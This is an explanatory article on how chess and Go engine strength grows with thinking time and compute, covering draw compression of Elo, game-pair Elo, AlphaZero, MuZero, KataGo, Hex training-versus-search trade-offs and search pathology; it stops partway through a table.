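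In 2020 Laskos withdrew his general claims about the gain per doubling and the rating of a perfect engine. He now thought that both depended on the openings, the opponents and how the rating model treats draws. A perfect player that set traps for imperfect opponents might have no upper limit to its rating. A 32-piece tablebase would also play perfectly, but it might rank below many flawed engines because it could draw games that they would win by provoking mistakes.

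### How draws compress Elo

The proportion of draws rose from 16% to 64% in the Houdini matches, and it had also risen with Fritz. More draws mean smaller Elo differences.

In an example from Stockfish, the winner of a match has 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. That is a score of 58.5%, which corresponds to a lead of just 60 Elo points. If only the 21 decisive games counted, the lead would be 391 points.

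High draw rates also put a limit on the difference that a match can show. If a proportion d of the games are draws, a side that never loses scores 1 − d/2, so its Elo lead is at most

400 × log₁₀((2 − d) / d).

If 50% of games are drawn, the limit is 191 points, and if 90% are drawn, it is 35. The limit was 428 points in Houdini's first match and 131 in its last. The last match therefore could not have shown a gain near 303 points, however much better the moves were.

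For modern engines the limit can be much lower. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) records an update to the model that Stockfish's developers use to predict self-play results. The model gives a 98.7% chance of a draw from a position that Stockfish scores as exactly level. At that draw rate, even a side that never lost would lead by less than 5 Elo points.

An Elo lead doesn't measure how often the weaker side wins. In Stockfish's match between a copy with 480 seconds per game and one with 60 seconds, the copy with more time won 561 games, drew 434 and lost 5, for a lead of 218 Elo points. It would have had the same lead if it had won 778 games, lost 222 and drawn none.

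When fastgm posted the Komodo results, the programmer Dann Corbit called the shrinking gains proof of "a fundamental flaw in the Elo model", since an engine obviously finds better moves in an hour than in a second. Sven Schüle replied that the engine's rating keeps rising and only the gains get smaller. Schüle is right about the arithmetic, and Elo predicts scores, as its designers intended. But the same improvement in moves can produce a smaller difference in score when most games are draws. H. G. Muller, in *Elo points gain from doubling time*, imagined a match with 90% draws, 9.9% wins and 0.1% losses. The Elo difference is only 34 points, although the stronger side wins 99 of every 100 decisive games.

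Houdini's gain from doubling its nodes shrank partly because more games were drawn. Up to 128,000 nodes, the copy with more nodes also became less dominant in the decisive games, with its wins per loss falling from 11.0 to 5.2. Beyond that, most of the measured decline came from the growing number of draws. Between the match at 256,000 nodes and the one at 8 million, the Elo gain fell by 43%, from 136 points to 78, while wins per loss only fell from 4.7 to 4.1. The smaller copy won just 70 games in the last match, so the true ratio there could be anywhere from about 3.2 to 5.4. Laskos extrapolated the ratio in two ways, one with it slowly falling and the other with it almost constant, and left the question open.

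### Unbalanced openings and game pairs

Testers can reduce the number of draws by choosing the starting positions, which are listed in an opening book. In a balanced book, neither side has much of an advantage, and two strong engines usually draw. In an unbalanced book, one side starts with a clear advantage, ideally one so close to the border between a draw and a win that small differences in play decide the result.

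One such game is weak evidence of which engine is stronger, because the side with the better position may win whichever engine plays it. So the engines play each opening twice with colours reversed, as in Heinz's matches, and testers treat the two games as a pair. If the favoured side wins both games, the pair ends 1–1. The stronger engine wins the pair if, for example, it wins with the better position and draws with the worse one.

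Counting pairs also avoids the mistake of treating every game as independent, which makes the error estimate wrong. In the forum discussion *Fixed nodes games and the pentanomial model* (2019), a participant named Michel tested whether the two games of a pair are independent and found a real correlation between them. He wasn't sure whether the openings caused it or the tendency of closely related engines to play similar games from the same position.

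A pair has five possible scores for the stronger engine: 0, ½, 1, 1½ or 2 points. Normalized game-pair Elo uses the number of pairs with each score, written here as n₀, n½, n₁, n₁½ and n₂:

100 × log₁₀((n₁½ + 2n₂) / (n½ + 2n₀))

The formula excludes pairs that end 1–1. A 2–0 win counts twice as much as a 1½–½ win because it is a full point above an even result instead of half a point. A ratio of ten to one gives 100 points.

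For example, Stockfish's developers played 35,840 pairs between versions 17 and 14 from an unbalanced book, with 10 seconds per game and 0.1 seconds per move for both sides. Version 17 scored 2 points in 3,291 pairs, 1½ in 25,598, 1 in 6,509, ½ in 432 and 0 in 10. The ratio is

(25,598 + 2 × 3,291) / (432 + 2 × 10) = 32,180 / 452 ≈ 71,

and 100 × log₁₀(71) is about 185 points. The ordinary Elo difference was 165.

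The developers describe this measure as nearly independent of the book. With a balanced book, version 17's ordinary Elo lead in the same match fell to 108, about a third lower, while the normalized lead fell only to 155. Normalized points and Elo points are different units, so the two scales should be compared by percentage change. Both kinds of measure also appear in Stockfish release announcements. Version 17.1, for example, gained up to 20 Elo points over its predecessor and won almost twice as many game pairs as it lost.

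### Stockfish 17 against Stockfish 14

The same set of matches shows how much of the decline in the gain per doubling is due to the scale. Stockfish 17 kept a fixed time limit while Stockfish 14 received the same time, then four, six and eight times as much. The developers ran the series at two limits, 10 and 60 seconds per game, and with both kinds of book. (The small allowance per move grew in proportion.)

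Giving Stockfish 14 more time reduces Stockfish 17's lead, and the size of the reduction is the value of the extra time. At the short limit with the unbalanced book, quadrupling Stockfish 14's time cut the lead from 165 to 42 Elo points. Two doublings were therefore worth 124 points, or 62 each. The table gives the same calculation for all four series.

| Openings | Stockfish 14's time | Elo per doubling | Normalized points per doubling |
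|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | 10 to 40 seconds | 62 | 72 |
| Unbalanced | 60 to 240 seconds | 38 | 61 |
| Balanced | 10 to 40 seconds | 49 | 66 |
| Balanced | 60 to 240 seconds | 26 | 52 |

With unbalanced openings, the gain per doubling falls by 39% in Elo but only 15% on the normalized scale. With balanced openings, it falls by 46% and 21%, respectively. More than half of the decline in Elo therefore comes from the Elo scale itself. The rest exceeds the statistical error, so returns still diminish on the normalized scale, but more slowly.

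The balanced book at the short limit also shows compression within a single series. The first two doublings of Stockfish 14's time were worth 49 Elo points each, and the third, from 40 to 80 seconds, only 26. On the normalized scale, the first two were worth 66 points each and the third 61. By the third doubling, 80% of all pairs ended 1–1, so ordinary Elo could increase very little.

Elo is a better scale than the normalized one for predicting how many points an engine will score in a tournament, and for that purpose the smaller gains are real. Any scale involves a choice about how much a draw should count, and a different choice would give a different rate of decline.

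Equivalent time odds avoid that choice. They are the factor by which the tester must multiply the weaker engine's time for the match to end level. A level match means a difference of zero on both scales, so the factor is the same on either.

At the short limit, Stockfish 14 needed about six times as much time to equal Stockfish 17. With exactly six times as much, it was 7 Elo points behind on the unbalanced book and 5 ahead on the balanced one. At the long limit, the developers put the factor at 16, which is an extrapolation because they measured only up to eight times. At eight times, Stockfish 17 still led by 50 normalized points on the unbalanced book and 48 on the balanced one. The last doubling had reduced its lead by 48 and 53 points respectively, so one more doubling should roughly close the gap on both books.

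On the balanced book, with equal time for both versions, Stockfish 17 won 31 game pairs for every one it lost in the 10-second games, and 103 for every one it lost in the 60-second games. Its lead in ordinary Elo nevertheless fell from 108 points to 72, which makes the versions look as if they were converging with more time.

According to the time odds, Stockfish 17 with 10 seconds is about as strong as Stockfish 14 with 60 seconds, and Stockfish 17 with 60 seconds is about as strong as Stockfish 14 with 960. So when Stockfish 17 gets six times as much time, Stockfish 14 needs 16 times as much to match it. In this range, one doubling for the newer version is worth about one and a half doublings for the older one.

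## How does strength grow with thinking time in AlphaZero-style engines?

AlphaZero-style engines examine far fewer positions than Stockfish or Houdini but evaluate each one with a large neural network, so extra search may strengthen them by a different amount. The earliest figures come from AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the leading Go professional Lee Sedol in 2016.

### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

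DeepMind rated AlphaGo on two sets of hardware. According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), the version with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs (the graphics processors that run the neural networks) was just short of 3,000 Elo, about 1,000 points above the best earlier program. The version with 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs passed 3,000. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) gives a rating of 3,144 for AlphaGo Fan, the large version that beat the professional Fan Hui. If the smaller version was rated about 2,900, then 22 times as many GPUs, or 4.5 doublings, added about 250 points, which is only about 55 per doubling. As with Stockfish, increasing thinking time by the same factor would probably have added more.

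AlphaGo Zero, the successor to AlphaGo, learned only from games against itself. Its raw network, which plays without any search, was rated 3,055, which made it almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan with all its hardware. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) puts the gap between this raw network and the full program at around 2,000 Elo points. A gap that large, taken literally, means the raw network would win one game in 100,000 against the full program. The gap covers every doubling from no search to full search, so it doesn't show whether the later doublings added less strength than the earlier ones.

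The better network also needed less hardware. AlphaGo Zero ran on 4 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol used 48. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero was rated about 4,500, compared with 3,739 for the older program.

### AlphaZero's thinking-time curve

AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) plotted its rating against thinking time per move. They did the same for Stockfish 8 in chess and for Elmo, a champion alpha-beta program, in shogi. On each graph, they set the rating of Stockfish or Elmo at 40 milliseconds per move to zero. They concluded that AlphaZero's search "scaled more effectively with thinking time" than either opponent's. They noted in a footnote that frequent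 draws compress the Elo scale in chess compared with shogi or Go.

The engines started from very different amounts of search. In chess, AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish 70 million, so in 40 milliseconds AlphaZero would search about 3,200 positions and Stockfish about 2.8 million. Houdini gained 280 points when Laskos doubled its search from 4,000 nodes, but only 79 when he doubled it from 2 million. Nodes mean different things in the two families of engine, but a program that has examined only a few thousand positions probably has more left to gain, whatever its algorithm. So the graph shows that AlphaZero gained more from an extra second on its hardware, but it is weak evidence that MCTS uses additional search better than alpha-beta does.

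In a 100-game match that Silver and colleagues ran at one minute per move, AlphaZero beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. That score corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points, the largest possible with that many draws.

Chess programmers objected to the conditions. Stockfish had a fixed minute for every move, so it could not save time on easy moves for difficult ones. It also had only 1 GB of hash table for 64 threads, enough to hold only a small fraction of the about 4.2 billion positions it would examine in a minute. A table that is too small does more harm in long searches than in short ones, so it may have made Stockfish's thinking-time curve flatter than it would have been with a larger table.

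In 2018 DeepMind published a revised version in *Science*, with a longer match on tournament clocks. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) reports that AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6. Because the other 839 games were draws, this is a lead of only 52 Elo points, although AlphaZero won about 26 games for each one it lost.

The *Science* version also replaced the thinking-time curve with a handicap test, in which Stockfish always had its full time and AlphaZero had less. AlphaZero still beat Stockfish in chess with a tenth of the time. Cutting AlphaZero's time tenfold therefore lowered its rating by fewer than 52 Elo points, or at most 16 per doubling. At tournament speeds, AlphaZero's chess rating increased only slightly with more thinking time.

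### AlphaZero at fixed numbers of simulations

The best figures for AlphaZero come from *Student of Games* (2021), a paper about another system, which plays poker as well as board games. For comparison, the researchers retrained AlphaZero with its original settings and rated it at several search budgets, in tournaments with 200 games per pairing.

In chess, AlphaZero gained 137 Elo points between 8,000 and 60,000 simulations per move, or 47 per doubling. In the same tournament, Stockfish 8 gained 148 points when it went from 4 threads and one second per move to 16 threads and four seconds. That is 16 times as much processor time, or 37 points per doubling. Part of Stockfish's gain came from extra threads, so doubling the time alone would probably have been worth slightly more. AlphaZero may still have gained more per doubling than Stockfish, but the difference is small.

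In Go, the gains were several times larger. The researchers rated AlphaZero at four stages of its training, and the table shows the Elo gain per doubling of simulations at each stage. (The first column of gains covers a factor of 2.5, converted to doublings.)

| Training steps | 800 to 2,000 | 2,000 to 4,000 | 4,000 to 8,000 | 8,000 to 16,000 | Whole range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 195 | 165 | 157 | 148 | 168 |
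| 200,000 | 190 | 171 | 194 | 182 | 185 |
| 400,000 | 240 | 231 | 217 | 220 | 228 |
| 800,000 | 266 | 192 | 232 | 264 | 241 |

The fully trained AlphaZero shows no diminishing returns from doubling its search, up to 16,000 simulations. A gain of 241 Elo points means the side with twice the search wins four games out of five. Only the least trained network gains less from each successive doubling.

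In this tournament, the better-trained networks also gained more from each doubling of search, even though a stronger network might be expected to leave less for search to correct.

The researchers ran a second tournament in Go with a different version of their own program. The fully trained AlphaZero with 800 simulations was 2,099 points above GNU Go, a much weaker program, in the first tournament and 2,394 above it in the second. Ratings that span such a large gap are clearly unreliable. The average gain per doubling, however, was 240 points in the second tournament and 241 in the first. (The two may share some games between copies of AlphaZero, which would make the agreement less impressive.)

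Not every program gets constant returns in Go. In the same tournament, Student of Games, whose search method also works for games with hidden cards, gained 124 points when its simulations doubled from 2,000 to 4,000, then 106 and 68 points from the next two doublings.

### MuZero and search in a learned model

AlphaZero is given the rules, so it can compute exactly which position follows from a move. MuZero, another DeepMind program, learns to predict the consequences of its actions and uses those predictions to search. Small errors in them could build up as the search goes deeper.

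Searching with a learned model did little harm in Go. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained MuZero with 800 simulations per move, which took about 0.1 seconds. When they gave it up to 10 seconds per move, it kept pace with AlphaZero, which used the exact rules.

More search helped much less on 57 Atari games. MuZero's average score rose slightly up to about 100 simulations, then levelled off and fell a little. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that MuZero's predictions were less accurate in Atari than in Go. MuZero played well even with a single simulation, so the policy network had apparently learned most of what search could add.

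*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) reports that MuZero's performance kept improving with more simulations in Go and in Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game. Performance stayed the same in Pong, where MuZero already achieved the best possible score, and fell in Ms. Pacman after thousands of simulations. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reports that search at playing time was crucial in Go but helped only slightly in most of the environments tested. More search can therefore make play worse if it relies on bad predictions. Ordinary chess and Go engines compute the next position exactly from the rules, but they can still misjudge its value.

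### A chess engine from 2026

Braun's engine is a recent, cheap example of the AlphaZero method. It learned chess in 2.5 days on one computer with eight consumer GPUs, rented for $43.20. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 TPUs for nine hours just to generate AlphaZero's chess games.

Braun rated the finished network at 1,658 Elo without search. For each larger budget, the engine played 100 games against each of two versions of Stockfish 13 with different node limits. The table gives the engine's rating based on its games against each opponent, with the gain per doubling since the row above in brackets. "Parallel passes" is the number of visits the engine had in progress at once.

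| Visits per move | Parallel passes | Rating from the stronger opponent | Rating from the weaker opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2,456 | 2,328 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2,925 (141) | 2,823 (149) |
| 10,000 | 4 | 3,114 (57) | 3,068 (74) |
| 100,000 | 16 | 3,251 (41) | 3,247 (54) |

Braun uses the ratings from the stronger opponents as the main results, because the scores in those matches were closer to 50%. In these ratings, the gain per doubling fell steeply, from 141 points to 57 and then 41.

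The changing opponents make the exact figures uncertain. Braun converted match scores into ratings using Meloni's published curve for Stockfish 13, so any error in that curve distorts the gains. Ratings from the two opponents differed by 128 points at 100 visits and 102 at 1,000, but only 4 at 100,000.

Braun's engine sometimes played the same opponent at neighbouring budgets, and these matches avoid the problem. Against Stockfish with 50,000 nodes, it scored 45% with 1,000 visits and 65% with 10,000, a gain of 43 Elo points per doubling. Against Stockfish with 100,000 nodes, it scored 52% with 10,000 visits and 70% with 100,000, a gain of 40 per doubling. Each gain has a margin of error of about 20 points. So the large drop in the gain per doubling after 1,000 visits is probably real, but there is little evidence of a further decline after 10,000.

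Running passes in parallel probably reduced the gains at 10,000 and 100,000 visits. When 16 passes run at once, each chooses its moves without the results of the others, so a visit in the largest search contributes somewhat less than a visit in a search that makes one pass at a time. Draws also compress the Elo differences, as in other chess matches, and 56 of the 100 games between the two strongest settings were drawn.

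Even so, the result is close to the 47 points per doubling that the retrained AlphaZero gained over a similar range. The two engines had vastly different training budgets, so low gains above several thousand visits may be typical of AlphaZero-style chess engines.

### KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained adversaries to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. To show how strong it was, they estimated its rating at different numbers of visits, using games between KataGo networks. They describe the rating as approximately linear in the logarithm of the visit count, with similar lines for weaker and stronger networks. Each doubling of visits would then add about the same number of rating points.

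The figures fit a straight line only roughly. The network called Latest was about 325 Elo points stronger with 8 visits than with no search, and about 1,762 points stronger with 512 visits. It therefore gained about 1,437 points over the six doublings from 8 to 512 visits, or about 240 per doubling, the same as the fully trained AlphaZero.

For an older network they call Original, Wang and colleagues estimated a gain of 834 points between 1,600 and 80,000 visits, or about 148 points for each of the 5.6 doublings. At 240 points per doubling, the gain would have been about 1,350 points.

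The lower figure could mean that KataGo's curve flattens at higher visit counts, or it could reflect the network, since less-trained versions of AlphaZero also gained less from search. Wang and colleagues estimated Original's strength at 80,000 visits by extending a straight line from lower visit counts, so the 834 points can't be used to tell whether the curve bends at higher counts. AlphaZero's constant gains up to 16,000 simulations are evidence against an early flattening in Go, but AlphaZero is a different program.

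KataGo needs little search to surpass human players. On a rating list where the best human had 3,845 points, Wang and colleagues placed Latest at about 2,738 without search, the level of a weak professional. They estimated that it surpasses every human when given more than 128 visits and reaches about 4,500 points with 512. These estimates depend on a long chain of comparisons between programs and assume that Elo differences can be added up. But the 512-visit estimate could be several hundred points too high and still exceed the best human's rating.

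### Buying strength with training instead of search

Jones studied AlphaZero-style programs in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. An existing program can play perfectly on a 9×9 board, so the ratings have a known upper limit. Jones saved networks at many stages of training and tested some of them with searches of 1 to 512 nodes per move.

Jones plotted each network's rating against the logarithm of the search budget and found S-shaped curves, in which the gain per doubling was small at first, then large, then small again. KataGo's early gains fit this pattern. If playing without search counts as one visit, Latest gained about 108 points per doubling up to 8 visits and 240 per doubling after that. A straight line that fits the middle of such a curve well can therefore fit poorly at both ends.

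Jones also compared computing power spent on training with computing power spent during play. Ten times as much training could replace about 15 times as much computation per move at the same strength. If C is the training compute and T the compute needed per move, then roughly

T ∝ C^(−1.18),

because log₁₀(15) ≈ 1.18. The exchange works only until the search has shrunk to a single node, since there is then nothing left to save.

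In Hex, each doubling of compute per move was worth roughly 130 Elo points in the steep part of the training curve. Ten times the training compute added about 500 points there, and fifteen times the compute per move, or 3.9 doublings, was worth about the same.

Jones had expected playing to need much less computation than training and was surprised that computation in one could so easily replace computation in the other. Jones's explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play across all the positions that may arise. However, the engine has to search again on every move, while training is done only once.

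AlphaZero's Go ratings provide a partial check of this exchange rate in a much larger game. After 100,000 training steps, AlphaZero had a rating of 2,088 with 16,000 simulations. After 800,000 steps, it had a rating of 2,099 with 800 simulations. Eight times the training therefore replaced about 20 times the search, compared with the factor of about 12 predicted by Jones's formula.

The rate was far from constant, though. Interpolating between the ratings gives the amount of search that each doubling of training replaced, starting from 16,000 simulations:

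| Training steps | Simulations needed after the extra training | Search replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 to 200,000 | about 2,200 | 7 times |
| 200,000 to 400,000 | about 4,300 | 3.7 times |
| 400,000 to 800,000 | about 11,700 | 1.4 times |

Jones's formula predicts that each doubling of training compute reduces the search compute needed for the same strength by a factor of 2.3. AlphaZero's network stayed the same size throughout, so further training eventually improved it less. Jones avoided this limit by comparing networks of many sizes and using the best available for each amount of compute.

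A larger network usually plays better but takes longer to evaluate each position, so the search makes fewer visits when computation per move is fixed. Neumann and Gros (2022) tested this trade-off with AlphaZero programs for Connect Four in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*.

In the first test, every network got 300 visits per move, regardless of how much computation it needed. Elo ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) until play was almost perfect. This means that the odds of winning follow a power law. A network with twice as many parameters as its opponent has odds of 2^0.88, or about 1.8 to 1, which is a gain of 106 Elo points per doubling.

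Neumann and Gros then fixed the total computation per move, so that networks needing more computation per evaluation got proportionally fewer visits. Among small networks, the larger ones still won, even though the smallest had up to a hundred times as many visits as the largest. Beyond a certain size, larger networks no longer had this advantage because too little search remained. With more computation per move, the advantage lasted up to a larger size. The best network for a fast game may therefore be smaller than the best one for a slow game.

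Braun's chess results contain a similar comparison. Braun trained a second network, with 13.4 times fewer parameters, to imitate the full-sized one. The small network was rated 2,697 with 10,000 visits and 2,873 with 100,000, a gain of 53 points per doubling. The full-sized network was rated between 2,823 and 2,925 with 1,000 visits, so the small network needed about 100 times as many visits to play at roughly the same level. If the computation per visit is proportional to the number of parameters, which is only a rough guide to actual speed, the small network used about seven times as much computation per move.

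## Why do the gains shrink, and why sooner in some games than in others?

In principle, the gain from each doubling of computing power could stay the same forever. Jones describes a simple model that Paul Christiano had pointed out. Each player draws one random number per unit of computing power, and the highest number wins. If one player draws 200 numbers and the other draws 100, each of the 300 is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two thirds of the time. It would win just as often with 2 million numbers against 1 million. Every doubling therefore gives odds of 2 to 1, a gain of 400 × log₁₀(2) ≈ 120 Elo points.

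Jones's Hex programs behaved much like this during training. In the steep part of the training curve, a program with about twice its opponent's training compute won roughly two thirds of the games. The fitted slope, about 150 points per doubling, is a little steeper than the model's. Jones suggests that each program may have a pool of strategies proportional in size to its compute, and that whichever program picks the better strategy wins. But on the existing evidence, Jones treats the resemblance as a coincidence.

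The gain stays constant in this model only because there is always a higher number to find. Suppose instead that the players pick whole numbers at random from 1 to 100, where 100 stands for perfect play, and that the game is a draw if their highest numbers are equal. Going from 10 numbers to 20 still adds 120 Elo points. Going from 50 to 100 adds 110, and the next three doublings add 87, 41 and 6. By the last doubling, both players nearly always have a 100.

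The first model therefore does not explain a falling curve. Perfect play is one possible limit, and Jones's search curves in Hex leveled off there. But gains can also shrink while both sides still make many mistakes, either because fewer of those mistakes decide games or because extra search repeats an engine's errors instead of correcting them.

### Fewer errors that decide games

In a simple model, two copies of an engine play each other, and one searches deeper. The first side to make a serious error loses, and the game is a draw if neither makes one. The deeper copy always makes a third as many serious errors per move as the shallower copy. The table shows the deeper copy's Elo lead as both copies improve, for a short game and a long one.

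| Serious errors per 1,000 moves (shallower copy, deeper copy) | Lead with 20 moves per side | Lead with 80 moves per side |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 30 | 177 | 196 |
| 30, 10 | 100 | 184 |
| 9, 3 | 37 | 111 |
| 3, 1 | 13 | 48 |

The deeper copy wins about three quarters of the decisive games in every row. Its lead shrinks only because more games have no serious error. In the short game, this happens almost immediately. In the long game, nearly every playing still contains a serious error in the first two rows, so the lead hardly changes until the engines become much more accurate. Heinz's matches with Fritz 6 followed a similar pattern up to about 10 plies.

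Althoefer showed the effect of game length more directly with a race game. Each player has one stone in a separate lane and moves it one or two squares at a time, and the first to reach the end wins. Moving two squares is always best, but this strategy isn't built into the program. For each possible move, the program plays a number of random games to the end, and it chooses the move with the best results. Althoefer matched the program against a copy that played twice as many random games per move, in races of four lengths. The table shows the scores converted into Elo gains.

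| Steps to the end | Largest gain from any doubling | 32 to 64 random games | 64 to 128 | 128 to 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 4 | 0 | not tested |
| 10 | 79 | 22 | 3 | 0 |
| 14 | 93 | 49 | 12 | 1 |
| 32 | 146 | 145 | 108 | 36 |

Longer races gave larger and longer-lasting gains. One reason is that they offer more chances to make a mistake. Another is probably that one wasted step in a long lane has less effect on the result of a random game, so the program needs more random games to detect the difference.

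### Checkers and Othello

Researchers first reported clearly shrinking gains in games other than chess. In August 1992, the checkers program Chinook lost a world championship match to Marion Tinsley, four wins to two. Schaeffer, Lu and colleagues (1993) then argued in *A Re-examination of Brute-Force Search* that additional search is no longer worthwhile beyond some point, and that checkers programs were close to that point. They called their evidence "anecdotal".

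According to Junghanns and colleagues, additional plies brought decreasing benefits in both checkers and Othello, while chess programs seemed to improve at a constant rate. The checkers program Chinook played copies of itself that searched two plies less, up to 21 plies against 19. Kai-Fu Lee and Sanjoy Mahajan had already run self-play experiments with the Othello program Bill, and Mark Brockington ran others with Keyano, up to 11 plies against 10.

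The evidence for this contrast was weak. The checkers programmer Martin Fierz calculated error bars for the Chinook matches, which had 40 games each. He recalled that they were 5 or 6 percentage points, too large for the decline to be statistically significant (Fierz, 2003, *In chess we will reach diminishing returns just like in Checckers 1994*). If these were single standard errors, as the number of games suggests, the 95% range was about 11 points either way.

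Heinz (2000) concluded in *Self-Play Experiments Revisited* that none of the published experiments in chess, checkers or Othello had demonstrated diminishing returns with confidence, and that there was therefore no basis for the "chess anomaly" others had claimed.

Fierz repeated the Chinook experiment with his own program in much longer matches and found a statistically significant decline. The original conclusion about checkers therefore seems to have been right, even though the original data couldn't support it.

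Fierz doubted, however, that the decline meant each extra ply prevented fewer bad moves. In checkers, players must capture when they can, so the number of pieces falls quickly. Programs also have endgame databases that give the exact result once few enough pieces remain. Search can reach these positions from very early in the game, so the program can make a losing mistake only in perhaps the first 10 to 20 moves. Searching deeper makes a mistake less likely on each of these moves and also leaves fewer of them.

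A program with a 2% chance of a losing mistake on each move has a 33% chance of making at least one in 20 moves, but only an 18% chance in 10. The match between the deeper copies will therefore have fewer decisive games, even if the extra plies reduce the error rate per move by the same factor as before.

*Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) later proved that perfect play also leads to a draw. So checkers programs were approaching a known limit in a game with few opportunities for error.

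The same argument applies less strongly to Othello. Every move fills a square, so the game lasts at most 60 moves, and a 10-ply search reaches the end only from around move 50. Deeper search reduces the number of moves on which the program relies on its evaluation function, but at 10 ply it still does so for most of the game.

Fierz thought this mechanism would have little effect in chess. He estimated that a chess game has about 100 moves on which a program can go wrong, so searching 19 plies instead of 9 would only reduce the number to about 90. He concluded that if a shortage of such moves caused the diminishing returns in checkers, chess would not show them. But Heinz had already found a decline in chess in his Fritz matches, and results from later engines confirmed it. In chess, more accurate play alone, without databases, can make games without a decisive mistake common.

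### Why the decline appeared late in chess

Junghanns and colleagues argued that the gains in chess appear constant because the programs make frequent errors, at least up to 9 plies, and because self-play games are long. A long game gives the deeper-searching copy many chances to benefit from the shallower copy's mistakes. In the model above, with 80 moves per side, cutting both error rates by two thirds lowers the deeper copy's lead only from 196 Elo points to 184, too small a difference for any of the early experiments to have detected.

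To find the decline without relying on match scores, researchers in 1997 had the chess programs Phoenix and The Turk search about 1,000 positions from self-play games to 9 plies and recorded when a deeper search found a new best move. In the same year, Junghanns and Schaeffer compared chess, Othello and checkers using a new measure in *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited* (1997). They argued that the linear gains reported for chess were misleading. They attributed those gains to properties of chess and of chess programs, and argued that the underlying tradeoff between search and knowledge was the same in all three games.

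Heinz was not convinced by the statistics of Junghanns and colleagues, but he then found the decline they expected in his own matches. It began within the 9 plies that earlier programs had reached. That fits the explanation Junghanns and colleagues gave if Fritz made fewer errors than those programs at the same depth, but Heinz did not measure Fritz's error rate. A change in game length can't account for the decline, since Fritz's games averaged between 63 and 68 moves at every depth.

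The same reasoning may explain why the fully trained AlphaZero showed no decline in Go up to 16,000 simulations. Go games are long, and programs at these search budgets may still make enough serious errors that searching more keeps winning games. This explanation is speculative because nobody can measure how far AlphaZero was from perfect play.

### Errors that more search repeats

In the Houdini matches, extra search evidently corrected a smaller share of the remaining mistakes at higher budgets, so a shortage of decisive errors can't explain the whole decline. The copy with more nodes won 11 games for every loss at the smallest budgets but only about 4 at the largest. If the extra nodes had kept reducing decisive errors by the same factor, this ratio should have stayed roughly constant.

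One reason could be that many evaluations in a search tree share the same error. Suppose an engine averages N evaluations, each with a typical error of s, and the errors have a correlation of ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical). The typical error of the average is

s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

If the typical error of one evaluation, s, is 0.2 and the errors are uncorrelated, averaging 100 evaluations reduces the typical error to 0.02. If the errors have a correlation of 0.25, it falls only to 0.101, and no number of evaluations can bring it below 0.1. An MCTS engine doesn't weight positions this evenly, but averaging still removes little of the error when a whole region of the tree contains a feature that the value network misjudges.

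An engine's play can stop improving while it is still bad, as Althoefer's method of playing random games shows. Suppose a move wins unless the opponent finds the one good reply among 20. Random opponents miss that reply 95% of the time, so the move may look better than a safe winning move that scores 80% in random games. Playing more random games then makes the program more likely to choose the wrong move. As the number of games grows, the program and a copy that plays twice as many settle on the same moves, and the score between them approaches 50%. Althoefer points out that this happens whether or not those moves are good.

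Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko, in *Search Versus Knowledge*, tested how evaluation errors limit minimax search. They used the chess endgame of king and rook against king, for which a database of 28,056 positions gives the exact number of moves to checkmate. They added random errors to these numbers, and White searched up to 32 plies using the corrupted values while Black always defended perfectly.

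With typical errors of 0.25 moves, White played almost perfectly without searching. With larger errors, deeper search improved White's play only up to a level that depended on the size of the errors. If the typical error was much more than 3 moves, White could not force checkmate within the 50 moves allowed.

The setup makes this limit stricter than it would be in a normal engine. White's search could detect stalemate and the loss of the rook, but not checkmate. The longest win takes 32 plies, so a 32-ply search that detected checkmate would have solved every position. Real engines can detect checkmate, but in most middlegame positions it is too many moves away for their search to reach.

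The experiment also showed that some shared errors do no harm. At the last level of the search, White chose the position with the lowest estimated number of moves to checkmate. This favoured positions whose estimates were too low, and that optimism carried up to the top of the tree. The search values therefore did not become much more accurate with depth, and some became less accurate. But the shift was similar for all of White's moves, so it barely affected which one looked best. After Sadikov and colleagues subtracted the average shift, the remaining error fell sharply with depth at first, then levelled off for the better evaluation functions.

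An error shared by every position in the tree largely cancels when the engine compares moves. An error misleads the engine if it affects the positions that follow one move more than those that follow another.

In Meloni's tests, Stockfish 13 with its handwritten evaluation was still about 100 Elo points weaker than the neural version at 64 million nodes per move. Its strength was therefore limited by its evaluation rather than by the ceiling of perfect play. In the mid-1990s, Chinook's developers similarly expected further progress in checkers to come from better knowledge rather than faster machines.

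### When deeper search makes decisions worse

In the early 1980s, Donald Beal and Dana Nau independently discovered games in which searching deeper consistently leads to worse decisions, an effect called search pathology. Beal had built a mathematical model to find out why scores passed up from a deeper search are more reliable than direct evaluations, but in the model the passed-up scores were slightly less reliable.

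*Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, 2018) explains the problem with a small example. A player has two moves, and each leads to a position that is either won or lost for that player. The evaluation function is wrong about each position with probability e, independently of the other. The table shows how often a one-ply search is wrong about the player's current position.

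| True results of the two moves | What makes the search wrong | Probability | If e is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both win | It misjudges both positions | e² | 1% |
| One wins, one loses | It misjudges only the winning position | e(1 − e) | 9% |
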